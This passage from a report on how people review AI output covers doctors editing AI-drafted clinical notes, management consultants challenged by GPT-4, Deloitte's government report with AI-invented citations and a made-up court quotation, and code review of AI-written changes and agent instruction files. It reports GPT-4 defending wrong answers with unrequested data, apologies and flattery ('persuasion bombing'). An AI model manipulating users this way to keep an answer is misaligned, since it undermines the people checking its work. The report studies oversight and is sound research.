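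Guo and colleagues had no recordings of the visits and did not verify whether the drafts were wrong or whether the doctors' changes corrected them. Their study shows that doctors changed many clinical details, but not how many errors they left in place.

### Why doctors edit the notes

The same group then interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine about why they edit the drafts (*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all of them used one of the products frequently. Twenty-six mentioned making the notes more professional or quicker to read. Twenty-five mentioned adding detail their specialty required, and the same number mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record.

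More of them therefore talked about presentation than about correcting errors, which should be weighed against the 7.2 percent in the table. But the reasons overlap. A neurosurgeon had to show an insurer that a patient had tried physical therapy for a certain number of weeks before an operation. Adding that history met an administrative requirement and also recorded a fact on which the patient's treatment depended.

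Many of the accuracy problems came from confusion over who had said what. One draft assigned a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss another patient's chemotherapy orders, and the software added them to the note. These sentences could look reasonable to an outside reader. The doctor knew they were wrong because she remembered whose transplant it was or why the nurse had come in.

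Doctors also added details the draft had left out, such as symptoms the patient had denied having. Some had changed how they spoke during appointments so that the software would capture more. If a patient pointed to a rash, for instance, one doctor would say aloud that it was on the right arm, which let the software record the location and reduced later editing.

The interviewed doctors gave vivid examples of checking drafts against memory, but these are self-reports. Frequent users who volunteer for an interview about editing may also be more careful than their colleagues.

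A British survey found wide differences in how many of their AI notes doctors say they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), Blease, Kharko and colleagues surveyed 1,003 general practitioners, 141 of whom used ambient AI. Of these users, 32 percent said they found errors often or always, and 14 percent described the errors as significant to critical. Forty-one percent said they corrected nearly all their AI notes, and 16 percent said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

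The doctors who corrected few notes may have had simple consultations and accurate drafts, or they may not have looked closely. The survey can't show which, because doctors can only report the errors they notice. Users most often named consultations with several people in the room as a source of errors (38 percent), followed by patients with complex histories (35 percent). The first matches the confusion between speakers at Irvine.

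### How a single word can change a diagnosis

Changing "due to" to "likely due to" makes the stated cause in a patient's note less certain, but the Irvine coders classified the edit as a matter of language and style. Because it adds only one word, someone counting edits would also give it less weight than a rewritten greeting.

Suppose a draft says that a patient's neuropathy (nerve damage) is due to diabetes. The next doctor who reads the note may take the cause as settled and not look for another, such as a vitamin deficiency. Changing the wording to "likely due to diabetes" gives that doctor a reason to keep looking if the patient doesn't improve. The edit changes the diagnosis from established to probable, though the symptoms and test results stay the same.

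A doctor could add "likely" for several reasons. Some of the clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed said they had expressed doubt during the visit and the software had left it out. "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive," said one. A doctor who adds "likely" to restore what she said has substantively reviewed the draft, because she has compared it with her memory of the conversation. So has a doctor who adds it after looking at the test results and deciding that they don't prove the cause.

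A doctor can also add the word out of habit. One specialist learned early on to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. A doctor might add phrases like this to every note without reconsidering the evidence. The edit would then be cosmetic for the doctor, even though it changed the meaning for the next reader.

In other cases, the note itself indicates what prompted the change. One draft at Irvine gave the diagnosis as dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles. The doctor changed it to a suspected drug reaction, and the note recorded a negative blood test for muscle inflammation, which is evidence for the change.

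Changes in terminology can be substantive too. Guo and colleagues describe one doctor's change from "a disintegrating disc" to "a bulging disc" as replacing a lay expression with a medical one. But a bulging disc in the spine is a more specific finding, and a patient might be relieved to read it. Style edits can change the substance of a clinical note because doctors use small differences in wording to record how sure they are. One British general practitioner complained that AI notes "don't capture the uncertainty and art of general practice".

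### Notes on patients the reviewers had never treated

Two hospital studies tested doctors on patients they had not treated, which helps separate knowing the case from having been in the room.

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, asked six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul to write discharge notes for 50 past cases. After a one-hour break, the doctors edited AI drafts for the same cases, presented in a different order. Their median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.

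The researchers then searched the 50 drafts for mistakes and found one invented detail, a statement that staff had applied a splint and a dressing. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. Their reviews typically took about half a minute. But each doctor had written their own note on the same patient shortly before, and could compare the draft with a judgment they had already made. Few doctors have that advantage at work, since the draft is meant to spare them from writing the note.

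One error and six doctors are also too few to estimate how often doctors catch invented details. The drafts left out an item in six cases, but in more than half of those the doctors' own notes had left out the same item, which suggests that most of these omissions were minor.

Three other emergency physicians rated the notes without knowing who or what had produced them. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the unedited drafts 4.45 for correctness, the edited drafts 4.38 and the doctors' own notes 4.20. They therefore rated the edited drafts as slightly less correct than the unedited ones, though more concise. The difference in correctness was small, the raters agreed poorly on correctness, and the difference was not statistically significant when Song and colleagues used only each rater's first 50 evaluations. Still, an edit can remove correct information as well as false information.

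The edited notes were also closer in wording to the AI drafts than to the notes the same doctors had written about an hour earlier, except for one of the six doctors, whose edited notes were about equally close to both. The other five may have found the drafts' wording acceptable, or the drafts may have influenced what they thought worth saying, as seems to have happened with the novice audio describers.

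In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) had ten resident physicians, who are still in specialist training, edit hospital courses, the parts of discharge summaries that recount what happened during a patient's stay. The researchers selected 100 stays of four to eight days at NYU Langone Health in New York and obtained two accounts of each, one by the patient's own doctors and one by a language model. The residents spent ten minutes with each patient's record, then had three minutes to improve each account without knowing whether the doctors or the model had written it.

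The residents changed 31.5 percent of the AI text and 44.8 percent of the doctors' text. Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs. They rated the edited AI versions more complete but found more invented or erroneous content in them. On invented or erroneous content, they saw no difference in 129 of the 200 comparisons, favored the doctors' version in 52, usually only slightly, and favored the AI version in 19.

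The residents had opened the record and knew they were supposed to remove invented statements, but some remained. Three minutes is a short time to check an account of a week in the hospital, which averages more than 280 words. The senior physicians attributed many of the problems to awkward language and events in the wrong order. The software had contributed to the ordering errors by working from summaries of summaries. It now links statements in the draft to the clinical notes, so doctors can check doubtful ones more quickly. Small and colleagues did not test whether doctors use these links.

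### Whether it helps to have been in the room

These studies measured different things, so any explanation drawn from comparing them is tentative. One possible explanation would account for both the careful edits at Irvine and the missed errors in the simulation. A doctor signing a visit note has just seen the patient and would notice when the draft is wrong, while a doctor answering a message has to open the record to find out, and may not bother.

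| Study | What the doctors reviewed | How they knew the case | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Replies to fictitious patients | From the simulated message | Planted errors that doctors missed |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Replies to real patients | From earlier care or the record | Draft text kept, and time taken |
| Guo and colleagues | Notes on their own visits | From the visit itself | Changes in edited notes |
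| Song and colleagues | Discharge notes on past cases | From writing their own note first | Time, ratings, and removal of one invention |
| Small and colleagues | Accounts of hospital stays | From ten minutes with the record | Text changed, and ratings by colleagues |

The Irvine interviews support the explanation most directly. Doctors there caught the spouse's transplant and the other patient's chemotherapy because they had been present. The software usually had no access to the patient's record, so it couldn't have detected even a misspelled name. The Seoul study suggests that doctors can catch errors without having been in the room, as long as they have worked out the facts before reading the draft. The residents in New York had less time to work out the facts of a much longer story, and they left some invented details in.

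In the simulation, lack of access to the patient's history was probably not the problem. Judging by the descriptions of the four errors, the doctors could have found at least three without opening a medical record. They needed only ordinary medical knowledge, such as current vaccination advice and the signs of a blood clot or ketoacidosis. Most of them missed these errors anyway. They may have read the draft's answer before forming their own, and then found it reasonable.

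A doctor who knows the facts can check a draft quickly, but she still has to compare it with what she knows. Even if she remembers every detail of a visit, she might sign the note without reading it.

The studies also differ in what was at stake for the doctors. At Irvine, the notes were legal records about real patients and the basis for billing, and most of the interviewed doctors gave these as reasons for editing. The simulation had no such consequences. When doctors in New York and the Netherlands answered real patients, they discarded or rewrote many drafts, so part of the apparent difference between notes and messages may come from comparing everyday work with a simulation.

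No study measured how many errors doctors missed in notes on their own visits. Biro and colleagues could count the doctors who overlooked each of the four errors because they knew where the errors were, but Guo and colleagues could count only what doctors had changed. If the Irvine doctors had corrected three wrong doses and missed six, Guo and colleagues would have recorded three medication edits and none of the missed errors.

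A doctor may not be able to check a whole visit note from memory. She was in the room, so she can tell that the patient never mentioned a transplant, but she may not remember whether last year's scan showed the left kidney or the right. She needs the record for that, just as she would when answering a message. Memory can help with messages too, since a doctor replying to a patient she has treated for ten years may know more about him than a colleague who met him that morning.

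A fairer test would plant the same errors in notes on a doctor's own visits and on a colleague's, then compare how many the doctor caught in each. It could also include replies to both doctors' patients. If doctors caught more errors in the notes on their own visits, with format and stakes held constant, that would be good evidence that having been in the room helps.

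## Consultants who questioned a chatbot, and a consulting report with invented sources

A doctor can check a doubtful line in an AI draft against the patient's record, but people who doubt a chatbot's answer often ask it whether it is sure, which is quicker. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a working paper by researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick, found that when management consultants challenged GPT-4's answers, it defended them with more data, argument and flattery. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

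### Seventy-two consultants and a choice of brands

Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and the replies, then categorized the persuasive tactics in the replies.

A companion paper covers 244 BCG consultants. According to Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, they received invented interview notes and business data on three brands and wrote a memo to the chief executive. Each memo got one score for whether it recommended the correct brand and another for how persuasive it was. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the persuasion study's sample as 244 too. The 72 are probably the members of that group who tried to validate GPT-4's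 answers, since Walsh describes them that way.

According to State of AI, a consultant's summary of the research, the consultants questioned the chatbot by checking a fact, pointing out an inconsistency, or disagreeing and offering an alternative. Skills4Good AI, a company that trains professionals to audit AI output, counts 132 validation attempts. That would be fewer than two per consultant, though one attempt may have taken several prompts.

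When a consultant first challenged a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, its next replies contained apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further questions, the replies mixed more kinds of argument. The researchers identified 14 tactics and grouped them under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal.

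| Appeal | What the replies contained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Apologies that treated errors as minor, displayed calculations, blame shifted to the user | "it seems you did not provide any financial data" |
| Logic | Comparisons, precise-looking figures, reframed analysis | Economic indicators that nobody had requested |
| Emotion | Agreement, praise, talk of "we" | "Your sharp eye for detail is precisely what makes this collaboration so effective" |

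Many consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions, so its replies would naturally contain more reasons. That is a simpler explanation for some of this material than the purpose suggested by the word "persuasion". But MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of data and analysis that the consultants had not requested, which could overwhelm them and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

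Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, objects that the study used a 2023 model and doubts that the task had a correct answer. The model's age limits what the study can tell us about newer ones. Whether the task had a correct answer matters because a consultant who changes her mind after a good argument hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The researchers could build a right answer into the case they wrote, but strategy questions outside an experiment are often open to dispute.

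Walsh doesn't report how often consultants gave in to a wrong answer, which would be the most important number. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) says only that consultants who worked closely with GPT-4 were "sometimes convinced" by its confident defense of wrong answers. State of AI goes further and claims that the people who push back hardest are the most likely to accept the original output. Supporting this claim would require comparing how often persistent and less persistent consultants gave in, and the summary gives no such figures.

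An earlier experiment shows that AI can mislead consultants on this kind of work. According to the investor Tunguz, those who used AI to draw strategic recommendations from business data were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. But some may have accepted the first answer, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of arguing with the chatbot.

### Why the chatbot can't confirm its own answer

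Suppose a consultant has a spreadsheet in which Brand A's revenue rose from $40 million to $50 million and Brand B's rose from $100 million to $115 million. GPT-4 recommends Brand B because it is "growing fastest". When she asks it to double-check, the reply contains an apology for the lack of detail, a table showing that Brand B gained $15 million and Brand A $10 million, and a paragraph on Brand B's strong market position.

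Every number in that table is correct, but the original claim is still wrong. Brand A grew by 25 percent and Brand B by 15 percent. The consultant could have learned this by doing two divisions on the spreadsheet. She asked GPT-4 instead and got a longer version of the same mistake, and she may now feel that she has checked the claim.

A chatbot's reply to a challenge comes from the same source as its draft, so it can't serve as an outside check, even though the exchange looks like an interrogation. The reply may add useful details, but a chatbot's confirmation of its own answer is no more a second piece of evidence than a witness's assurance that his testimony is true.

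Some of the consultants' challenges began with outside evidence. A consultant who noticed that a figure conflicted with the business data had compared the draft with a source, and one who proposed a different brand had used her own judgment. The problem arose if she then let GPT-4's reply settle the disagreement. Pointing out an inconsistency within the draft shows only that at least one of two statements is wrong, not which one.

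A chatbot's reply can still help if it leads the reviewer to something she can examine herself, such as a page in the interview notes or a formula. The check happens when she opens the notes or does the calculation.

Language models can also agree with users too readily. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more susceptible to a user's rebuttal when it included detailed reasoning, even if the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. Casual feedback swayed them more than formal criticism, even when the user gave no justification. So if GPT-4 had dropped Brand B as soon as the consultant objected, she would have had little reason to trust that answer either, since it might have agreed just as quickly if she had suggested a third brand.

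These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't contradict the BCG study. But they mean a reviewer can't judge whether an answer was right by whether the model stuck to it or apologized.

### The consultants who did the sums themselves

The companion paper sorted the 244 consultants by how they worked with GPT-4. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it throughout the task. "Centaurs" kept control of the analysis and used GPT-4 for particular jobs. "Self-automators" handed over nearly everything.

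| Working style | Share of consultants | Accuracy of the recommendation | Persuasiveness of the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Lower than centaurs | About equal to centaurs |
| Centaur | 14% | Highest | About equal to cyborgs |
| Self-automator | 27% | Lower than centaurs | Lowest |

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives an example of a centaur's method. The consultant asked GPT-4 how to calculate an industry's growth rate between two years, then did the calculation in Excel. The formula could have been wrong, but the consultant could look up the formula elsewhere, and the numbers came from the client's data.

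Among the self-automators, 44 percent submitted GPT-4's output without changing a word and may have been rubber-stamping it. The rest made only cosmetic edits. The two groups were roughly 12 percent and 15 percent of all 244 consultants.

The consultants were motivated professionals who knew researchers were studying their work. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that wholesale copying is much more widespread in many other organizations. That is her impression, and the experiment didn't measure it.

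The centaurs, who did the core analysis themselves, were more accurate, but the results don't prove that this was the reason. Consultants chose their own way of working, and those who were already good at this kind of problem may have felt less need to rely on GPT-4. There were also only about 34 centaurs. A stronger experiment would assign consultants to the three working styles at random.

The cyborgs made less accurate recommendations than the centaurs, which is surprising because they seemed to review GPT-4's work carefully. They questioned it, broke the task into steps and asked it to verify its work. Their memos were as persuasive as the centaurs', so a chief executive reading one of each would have had no easy way to tell which consultant had analyzed the data independently.

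### Whether a second model would help

The researchers recommend training employees to recognize persuasive tactics and to check facts outside the chat. They also suggest instructing the model to reply in a neutral, academic style. That might make a wrong answer less persuasive, but it wouldn't correct a false claim such as "Brand B has the highest growth rate."

For organizations, they propose "judge agents", separate language models that criticize another model's output and raise counterarguments. These judges would run alongside the drafting system, so oversight would not depend on an occasional skeptical employee. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, quote the working paper's call for "parallel agents or complementary mechanisms of oversight".

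Walsh doesn't describe any test of these remedies. The consultants worked with a single chatbot, so we can't tell from their conversations whether a second model would have caught its errors. Ferrazzi and Smith give the example of Scout, a company whose software uses competing agents, voting records and a dedicated critic, but they don't report how many mistakes it finds.

One clear advantage of a judge model is that it didn't write the draft and need not see the conversation in which a user and a chatbot argued over it. But it may have been trained on much the same text as the first model and share some of its errors. Kim and Khashabi warn against relying on language models for judgment tasks without allowing for how the conversation frames the question, and their warning applies to judge models too.

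The material the judge receives probably matters as much as its independence. A judge that reads only the memo might notice that two paragraphs contradict each other, but to find the mistake about Brand B, it needs the spreadsheet and has to calculate the growth rates. Someone could test this by giving a judge's criticism to half the consultants and comparing how many in each half chose the correct brand. They should also count how often the judge objected to correct memos, because consultants may treat a judge that raises many false alarms the way the breast radiologists at Urbanside treated their software's marks.

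Lifshitz told Walsh, "The entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." That is too broad a conclusion to draw from 72 people, one task and one model. The evidence is mainly about reviewers who only question the chatbot that wrote a draft, and much less about reviewers who open the data. In the companion study, the consultants who kept control of the analysis did best.

### Invented sources in a government report

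In December 2024 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. Under the framework, an IT system automatically penalizes people on unemployment benefits who miss their obligations. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) describes the job as examining the system against policy, business rules and IT. The contract was worth about 440,000 Australian dollars.

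The report came out in July 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*, the report found system defects and poor "traceability", meaning that rules in the framework were hard to follow back to the legislation behind them. In August the press reported that some of the report's sources were false. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had identified the errors and attributed them to AI.

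The report cited academic works that don't exist. It also attributed a quotation to *Amato v the Commonwealth*, which the Federal Court decided in 2019, but Region, an Australian news site, calls the quotation "totally made-up". The case is real and only the quotation was false, although Storyboard18 describes the case as fabricated. A false quotation from a real case is harder to spot, because a reader who searched for the case would find it and might not check the quotation. Lawyers have filed similar fabrications in court.

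Deloitte investigated, and DEWR posted a corrected report on Friday, October 3, just before a long weekend in much of the country. The new version removed more than a dozen errors. DEWR had also replaced the report's companion document, a Statement of Assurance from June, with a version updated on September 26. On February 3, 2026, DEWR replaced the final report again, "to address identified corrections".

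Deloitte agreed to return the last installment of its fee. The Australian Greens, a political party critical of the firm, reported in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) that the Department of Finance told a Senate hearing the amount was $97,587, or about 22 percent of the contract. Finance admitted that it had learned of the errors from the media, and called Deloitte's behavior "troubling" but not unethical. Labor senator Deborah O'Neill wanted a full refund, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

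The Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) lists the commissioning of Deloitte and the use of AI in the report among the topics for October 9. The committee discussed the firm's use of AI again on December 3. That day, officials told another committee that Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the government's list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

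### Two uses of AI, only one of them in the corrected report

Deloitte had told its client, DEWR, about at least some of its use of AI. According to a document that the Australian Department of Finance released under freedom-of-information law, Deloitte prepared a proposal setting out the tools, the risks and ways to reduce them. After an internal assessment, DEWR agreed to a set of ChatGPT-based tools on its own computer system.

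But the approval covered technical work. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* quotes correspondence about the contract and lists the approved tasks as reading code, documentation and mapping workflows. Deloitte had also used two tools, MyAssist and ChatGPT, to summarize a legal case and to complete and format citations, which it called "publishing-related tasks". The firm confirmed the tools had "likely contributed" to the errors.

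The corrected report added a disclosure that mentions only the approved GPT-4o tools on the department's system, not the tools that probably produced the false sources. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of a newspaper article, says the approved tools were meant to deal with "traceability and documentation gaps". *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*, a news report, notes that Deloitte did not give AI as the reason for the errors.

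By calling these tasks "publishing-related", the firm grouped them with presentation. Formatting a citation means moving the year or italicizing the title, and a mistake there is usually harmless. Completing a citation means supplying an author, title or date that the draft lacks, which is a factual claim. Summarizing a judgment is legal work, even when the purpose is to fit a layout. People who think of a task as presentation are less likely to send its results to someone who checks facts.

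### Did the errors affect the substance?

DEWR said Deloitte had confirmed that "some footnotes and references were incorrect", and that the substance of the review remained and the recommendations had not changed. According to People Matters, Deloitte also maintained that the errors did not affect the "substantive content, findings or recommendations".

There is a reasonable case for this. Deloitte examined a computer system, and a defect it found in the software is still there even if the footnote beside that finding cites a book that doesn't exist. Many references in consulting reports are background reading, and removing one may not affect the main argument.

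However, the fact that Deloitte left the recommendations unchanged doesn't show that they were still justified. To show that, someone would have to identify the claim each false source supported and check whether other evidence supported it. If there was none, the claim should have been removed too, along with anything that depended on it. Neither DEWR nor Deloitte mentioned such a check in these statements, and both had an interest in the outcome. Deloitte wanted to keep most of its fee, and DEWR had commissioned and published the review.

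The invented court quotation is the hardest error to dismiss as a footnote problem, because part of the review concerned whether the system's rules matched the law, and a judgment is evidence of what the law is. The report's legal conclusion may still be right, but the quotation can't support it.

Rudge and the press found the kinds of errors that outsiders could check for, such as a nonexistent book, which anyone can discover by searching a library catalog. Few people outside the department could check how the approved AI tools read the system's code, even though that work bore on traceability, one of the main subjects of the findings. Nobody has reported errors in that part of the review, but this is weak reassurance because so few people could have noticed them. That doesn't show the technical analysis was wrong, and Deloitte's proposal had at least identified risks in that work and ways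 to reduce them.

### What is known about Deloitte's own review

Deloitte publicly emphasizes that people must always review AI output, according to RealKM. This report was published with false references, so any review it received failed to remove them. The errors alone don't establish who reviewed the report, how long they had, what they were supposed to check, or whether anyone opened the cited sources.

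The errors suggest that nobody successfully looked up every reference in the final version and acted on the result, but they don't show that nobody checked anything. Several kinds of review could have let them through. A partner might have approved the report without reading it. An editor might have made the notes consistent without searching for the works. Or specialists might have tested the technical findings for weeks and left the references to someone else.

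The order of the work may also have mattered. Teams often complete citations and fit summaries into a layout near the end of a project, so a reviewer could have honestly approved a sound draft before the tools added the false details. This is a guess, and testing it would require the dated drafts and a record of who approved which version.

DEWR could also have checked the report before publishing it, but replaced it only after the press had reported problems. The department might have assumed that references from a large consulting firm needed no checking, just as readers may have trusted them because they appeared on a government website. Rudge, who wasn't responsible for releasing the report, caught the problems after publication by comparing its claims with what actually existed.

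### Experts who receive more drafts than they can read

Even reviewers who know they should look up the sources may not have time. Tate and Yang, of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, describe this problem in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*. Their evidence comes from a panel of industry practitioners, held for business students, and from speaking with organizations. They don't say how many people they spoke with, how they chose them or what they asked. The article usefully describes how some experts see their jobs, but it can't show how common these experiences are.

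They describe a new division of labor between "content creators" and "content reviewers". The creators know how to prompt AI tools and can produce proposals and reports in fields they know little about. They send these to the reviewers, experts who are expected to correct errors, remove invented statements, improve the quality and give final approval. A creator may need 15 to 30 minutes to generate a plausible 50-page report, while the reviewer spends hours reading and rewriting it.

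Tate and Yang estimate that the creator used to do about 80 percent of the work and the reviewer 20 percent, and that the creator now does less than 20 percent and the reviewer more than 80. These are round figures, and they don't necessarily mean that each review takes longer. Suppose a report once took 80 hours to write and 20 to review. If AI cuts the writing to five hours and the review still takes 20, the reviewer's share rises to 80 percent.

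The reviewer is overloaded as the number of reports grows. In the same example, a creator working 40 hours a week could now finish eight reports, which would need 160 hours of review, the work of four full-time experts. If the organization has only one expert, most of the reports must wait or go out with far less checking. One panelist compared the reviewer's job to "drinking from a firehose".

Tate and Yang write that reviewers sometimes have to "let it go" because they can't keep up with the speed and volume. They don't explain exactly what this involves. An expert might approve a report unread, which would be rubber-stamping, or fix the worst sentences and hope the figures are right, which would be cosmetic review. She might also check the main conclusion and skip the appendices, which could be a sensible use of limited time if she tells the client which parts she left unchecked.

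The pressure may increase as organizations cut staff. A senior manager at a multinational company told Tate and Yang that the company aimed to shrink its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months and needed to find out how AI could make this possible. In the organizations they spoke with, experts facing unrealistic expectations suffered from burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover.

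Tate and Yang warn that less experienced colleagues may replace the experts who resign and may be more willing to trust AI output and sign it off quickly. They give no figures for this risk. If it happened, the backlog of unreviewed reports would shrink, and a manager who tracked only the backlog might conclude that the new reviewers were doing better than the old ones.

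## Approval of AI-written code, agent instructions and test reports

Nobody outside Deloitte can say who checked its report, because consulting firms rarely publish their drafts or their reviewers' comments. Software teams keep much fuller records. A programmer usually proposes a change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on and approve before someone merges it. The website that hosts the code records who took each step and when. Researchers have used these records to study far more reviews than they could observe in person.

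### What a pull request records

Suppose a programmer at an online shop wants to let customers reset their passwords. She gives the job to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run code largely on its own. The agent saves its work in batches called commits. The programmer then opens a pull request, which shows her colleagues every line the change would add or remove. Automated tests run, and bots may post comments within seconds.

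On GitHub, the best-known of these websites, a colleague who reviews the change can comment on it, request changes or approve it. He might comment beside one line that the reset link never expires, and request changes. The agent fixes the link in a new commit, he approves, and someone merges the code. If the code causes trouble a week later, the team can undo the merge with another pull request, called a revert.

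These entries allow fairly exact measurements. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split the life of a pull request into the time before it opened, the wait for a first human review, and the time from that review until someone merged or closed it. They first removed bots, which had produced about 38 percent of the review entries. Bots can respond within seconds, so including them would have made human reviewers look faster than they were.

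A request for changes is informative because anyone can read the reviewer's objections and see whether the author then changed the code. An approval without a comment is much harder to interpret. The reviewer may have run the code and tried several expired links, or may have clicked the button without checking anything, and GitHub stores the same entry in both cases. A merge that is never reverted doesn't show that anyone checked the code either.

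### Changes to the instructions that steer coding agents

Many teams keep a file of instructions for their coding agents, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It lists conventions to follow, commands to run and folders to leave alone. An agent may apply a mistaken line in this file to everything it does afterward. Programmers can test code by running it, but no standard test detects an outdated or unnecessary English sentence, so a mistake in the file can last until a person notices it. One such file contained an instruction to build a program with a version of the Go programming language that did not yet exist.

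That example comes from *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), which covers 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files in 2,246 popular GitHub projects. About a third carried explicit signs that AI had written or helped to write the change. In 69 percent, the instructions were part of a larger pull request, so reviewers had to divide their attention between them and code and other files.

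The researchers looked for comments on the instruction change from anyone other than its author. They counted a comment as substantive if it raised at least one concern about the change, for example about its content or placement, and as hollow if it mentioned the file without evaluating it.

| Review of the instruction change | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No review of any part of the pull request | 721 | 25.1% |
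| Review of other parts only | 949 | 33.1% |
| Only hollow comments on the instructions | 408 | 14.2% |
| At least one substantive comment on the instructions | 792 | 27.6% |

Yang and colleagues report that 71.9 percent of the pull requests had no substantive review and 27.6 percent did. Every pull request must belong to one group or the other, so the figures should add up to 100 percent, but they add up to 99.5. The first three rows of the table contain 2,078 pull requests, or 72.4 percent, so the published 71.9 percent appears to be about 14 pull requests too low. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which is too small to affect its conclusion.

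Of the 4,789 comments on the instructions, 66.9 percent were substantive and the rest were hollow. Among comments from people, 73.9 percent were substantive, compared with 57.4 percent of those from AI reviewers. People's hollow comments were usually bare approvals such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), which made up 18.9 percent of all human comments. AI reviewers' hollow comments were usually file-by-file summaries of the change with no judgment of it, which made up 39.5 percent of all AI comments.

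The summaries may mislead more than the bare approvals. Most programmers know that "LGTM" can mean very little, but a long, well-organized comment might lead a colleague to assume that the reviewer evaluated the change.

### What the 71.9 percent can and can't show

The classification of comments as substantive or hollow looks reliable. Two researchers coded nearly all of the 1,200 pull requests that had comments on the instructions, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each comment. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.918 (the coders of the visit notes at Irvine reached 0.568). The earlier step of deciding which comments concerned the instructions was less certain. Fixed rules, such as whether a comment was attached to a line of the instruction file, settled about 92 percent of those decisions. Coders judged the rest by hand and agreed only moderately, with a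 kappa of 0.630.

But the study could only classify what reviewers wrote. A reviewer who ran every command in the file, found they all worked and typed "LGTM" would have left a hollow comment. One who read the code and the instructions in a larger pull request and approved it without commenting would probably count as having reviewed neither. The 71.9 percent is therefore the share of changes on which nobody wrote down a concern, and the share nobody checked may be lower.

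Other features of the study suggest that the headline figure overstates human review. AI was the only reviewer on 194 of the 792 changes with substantive review. People took part in reviewing 595 of the others, so they can have raised a concern about at most 21 percent of all the changes. Yang and colleagues also included only pull requests with at least one comment from somebody other than the author, even if it was a bot's notice that it had skipped the review, so the study leaves out changes that went through without one.

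Their criteria also allowed changes that teams never merged. Some of the unreviewed instructions may therefore never have reached an agent, and a maintainer who has decided to reject a change has little reason to comment on its details.

### What people caught that AI reviewers missed

When people did comment on the instructions, they often found problems that took knowledge of the project to spot. At PrivateBin, a reviewer pointed out that the instructions described a folder that the project didn't have. At Langfuse, another noticed that the proposed permissions would let Claude open a settings file, where programmers often keep passwords, and send the contents to a language model. Of the human comments, 24.6 percent concerned something missing from the instructions, compared with 5.4 percent of AI comments. AI reviewers more often mentioned spelling and formatting (19.0 percent of their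 comments, compared with 2.8 percent of human comments).

In 139 cases, a person and an AI both reviewed instructions that had been written with AI. In 109 of them (78 percent), the person raised at least one substantive concern that the AI had missed.

These figures show what AI reviewers mentioned, which may depend on what people had set them up to do. Yang and colleagues therefore had three widely used coding tools review 446 of the pull requests with access to the whole project. People had raised 1,912 concerns about these changes that the researchers had checked and judged valid. The best tool found 3.9 percent of them and the worst found 1.3 percent. One person had objected that the instructions mentioned a folder that did not exist, but one of the tools praised the same passage for describing the folders correctly.

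The tools got no credit for finding valid problems that people had overlooked, so the test doesn't measure everything an AI reviewer might contribute. Each tool also had only one attempt. The same kinds of tool do considerably better on ordinary code, where single tools in other benchmarks caught 20 to 32 percent or more of the concerns that people raised.

Where the outcome was on record, the author of the change had acted on 71 percent of the concerns that all three tools missed. The method accounts for some of this, since the researchers treated an author's response as one sign that a concern was valid. But authors had acted on only 55 percent of the concerns that the tools found, so the tools weren't picking out the ones that mattered most to authors.

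### A company that doubled its output

Yang and colleagues compared individual changes across thousands of projects. Another team, He and colleagues, followed one medium-sized software firm for more than two years while AI took over most of its programming. The firm paid for AI tools without limiting their use. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

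The full data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The main comparison is limited to the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. Their average number of pull requests a month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labeled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

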